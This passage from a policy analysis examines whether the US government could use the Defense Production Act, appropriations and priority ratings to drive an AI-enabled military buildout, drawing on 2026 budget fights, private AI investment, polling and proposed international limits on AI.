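Congress didn't pass the package. Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill* that House Republicans proposed $60 billion for defense in July and passed their budget blueprint in the House by two votes. The Senate didn't vote on a blueprint before the November midterms. Later that month Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

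The regular budget provided much less. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) provided just over $2.9 billion for the DPA and two other industrial programs combined. On December 5 the government was still running on stopgap funding, which held most programs at their 2026 levels. The DPA's regular 2026 level was $322 million a year.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would move nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the regular budget, and it includes $40.6 billion for multiyear contracts covering nine types of munitions. The committee argues in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time money discourages companies from investing, because a company deciding whether to build a plant wants to see orders in later years too. It also notes that the Pentagon had committed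 only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it. Long contracts can finance a factory about as well as a DPA subsidy can, so the failure of the DPA request doesn't rule out a military buildout.

Multiyear contracts fit an AI-driven buildout less well. The committee warned against them for programs with immature designs, and noted that they make it harder to pay for unforeseen needs. An AI-designed interceptor would be immature and unforeseen. The same bill has $1.9 billion for munitions new to the arsenal, including low-cost missiles. That is about a twentieth of the amount for the multiyear contracts. The stopgap law also restricts new multiyear contracts, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* explains.

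All this counts against the emergency view at level 3. A real war had depleted American stocks, and the president's party controlled both houses of Congress, yet he couldn't get the money. But the war was also part of the reason. When the House passed its defense policy bill by 216 to 212 in July, Democrats opposed it mainly because of Iran, according to Lee (2026), *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. An AI lead wouldn't raise that objection, and the CHIPS Act passed with votes from both parties.

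### When private money makes compulsion unnecessary

According to the committee, the Senate bill would bring defense spending to 3.22 percent of national output. The share was about 14 percent at its Korean War peak, so the country could afford a much larger buildout if Congress wanted one.

Private companies are already paying for a large AI buildout. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were together planning roughly $650 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly for data centers and chips. That equals about 2 percent of American output, although some of it is for other purposes and some goes abroad. The total is more than twice the $285.6 billion that the Senate bill provides for buying weapons.

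With that much private money available, the government has little reason to subsidize ordinary AI chips or data centers. It can buy computing like anyone else, and the Pentagon has tried to. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", mainly computing that the government would own. That request was in the stalled package too. The $46 billion equals about 7 percent of what the four companies planned to spend, and a 30 percent premium on it to get served first would cost about $14 billion. A president would probably rather pay that than fight the cloud companies.

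The calculation would change if the Pentagon wanted much more, such as half of what the four companies were buying. That would cost $325 billion at ordinary prices, and a 30 percent premium would add almost $100 billion. DX ratings (level 2) would save the premium and shorten the wait. But appropriators would still have to approve the $325 billion, equal to nearly a third of the Senate defense bill.

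A president could avoid needing an appropriation from Congress by letting a favored AI company place and pay for priority orders itself, as Biden let infant formula makers do, or by allocating chips to it at level 4. The companies that lost chips would probably fight this harder than they would fight a military order, because the chips would go to a competitor.

Private investment also causes some of the shortages that tempt governments to use compulsion. Data centers compete with arms plants for transformers, gas turbines and electricians. If the AI boom ended, suppliers would have idle capacity and welcome military orders.

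### Where private money stops

Only governments buy missile interceptors, so investors won't build a plant to make them until they see a contract. Compulsion adds little, because the plant's owner would be glad to sell. The owner needs level 3 money or a long-term order.

The same is true of many weapons ingredients. The largest item in the Pentagon's one-time DPA request was $6.8 billion for the supply chain of critical chemicals. Microelectronics would have received $1.8 billion, or 6 percent of the request, for things like radiation-hardened chips and secure packaging. Commercial AI spending mostly doesn't reach these parts of the chip industry.

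Minerals have civilian buyers, but a Chinese producer can cut its prices and bankrupt an American mine before the mine repays its loans. The Pentagon asked for $48.7 billion for critical minerals across several programs, including $18 billion for the national stockpile. It also asked for $20 billion to support up to $200 billion in loans to companies in the defense supply chain. The loans can exceed the funding because the government has to set aside only what it expects to lose. If it expected to lose ten cents on each dollar, $20 billion would cover $200 billion in loans.

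Electrical transformers are the hardest case because utilities and data centers want more of them, but a manufacturer may hesitate to build a plant that could sit half idle after the boom. The government could put a priority rating on transformers for an arms factory, but some town would then wait longer for its own unless the government also promised to buy enough transformers to justify a new plant (level 3).

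### Whose consent each level needs

| Level | Who must agree | Who could still obstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | The president or an authorized agency | Companies that challenge the demand |
| 2. Priority ratings | An authorized department, or the defense secretary or deputy for DX; appropriators if the government is the buyer | Displaced customers |
| 3. Public money | The president, appropriators and a company willing to take the money | States that control permits |
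| 4. Allocation | The president, or an agency acting for him | Displaced customers, in court and in Congress |
| 5. Compulsory orders and seizure | The president; under section 18, Congress must also have authorized the goods | Owners, judges and the plant's workers |
| 6. Prices, wages and labor | Congress and the president, through a new law | Unions and employers |

Levels 1 to 4 also depend on the two committees that oversee the DPA, House Financial Services and Senate Banking. Most of the act expires periodically, so their members can demand changes at each renewal. If a president angered them by rationing chips, the power to ration anything might lapse within months.

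In February 2026, after Hegseth threatened Anthropic, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning the DPA against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus in support of a strong DPA", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Warren is the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Mesa reports that Democrats take control of Congress in January, so she could soon lead the committee.

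The consensus survived that episode, at least in the House, where the 41–0 committee vote for H.R. 7688 came seven weeks later. The vote is good evidence that both parties want to keep the DPA, but much weaker evidence that they would accept level 4 action over an AI lead, since members of both parties have data centers and cloud companies in their districts.

Unions would probably support a new arms plant because of the jobs, but they might not support one that runs mostly on robots. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and later won limits on it. A priority rating can't settle a dispute like that, and a fast AI buildout could revive the kind of labor conflict that led to most of the wartime plant seizures.

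States can slow construction by withholding permits, and New York kept opposing the Constitution Pipeline after the Energy Department offered money. The federal government can sometimes override a state, but that takes another legal fight. A president who wanted to build factories quickly would probably choose states that supported them.

### What Americans tell pollsters

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that, in a survey of 5,023 American adults, half were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

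They also seem reluctant to rush AI development. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, asked about 3,100 adults to choose between two policies. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent wanted AI developed as fast as possible even with fewer rules. The question didn't mention China, and naming a rival would probably have raised support for faster development.

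In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, 48 percent said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, 24 percent said it should be allowed to, and the rest weren't sure. The question was about who decides to kill, so someone who dislikes AI targeting might still want an AI-designed interceptor that protects American cities.

These polls predate the war with Iran and Claude Mythos Preview, so opinion may have shifted. They also didn't cover rationing chips or taking over plants. They suggest that a president couldn't rely on enthusiasm for AI to win support for an unpopular order, and would do better to justify it by talking about missiles.

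### Limits instead of factories

Alarm about AI could also lead to agreements to slow it down. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). The same day, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

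Neither proposal would stop a government from building missiles. A limit on more capable models might even make arms factories a better investment, because an interceptor designed with current AI would take longer to become obsolete. A limit would also give rivals time to catch up, so a leading country that accepted one might hurry to build weapons while it was still ahead.

Governments have combined restraint with a buildup before. In 1972, after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses and missile launchers, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress he could support the agreements only if it also funded new weapons, including the Trident submarine. Congress approved the agreements and paid for Trident. In December 2026, senators were discussing a smaller bargain of this kind. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown,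 Fund Military*, report that Republicans were warming to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations against Iran while paying to replace munitions.

The two aims would conflict most over computing. If Washington put DX ratings on chips for a government AGI project, it could hardly ask Beijing to respect a limit on AGI. It could instead reserve chips to run existing models that design weapons, which a limit on new models would allow. But a foreign government can't easily tell whether a data center is being used to design drones or to train a better model, so it would want inspections, which the Pentagon would strongly oppose.

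Officials could also use the DPA to enforce restraint. Level 1 reports like those Biden required in 2023 would help them check whether companies were keeping to a limit, and level 4 allocation could deny chips to a company that broke it. AI companies that agreed among themselves to hold back their products might face antitrust suits, but the act's voluntary agreements offer some legal protection. Congress wrote that protection to help companies cooperate for national defense, usually by producing more. A company that wanted to keep racing would ask a court whether the protection covers an agreement to slow down.
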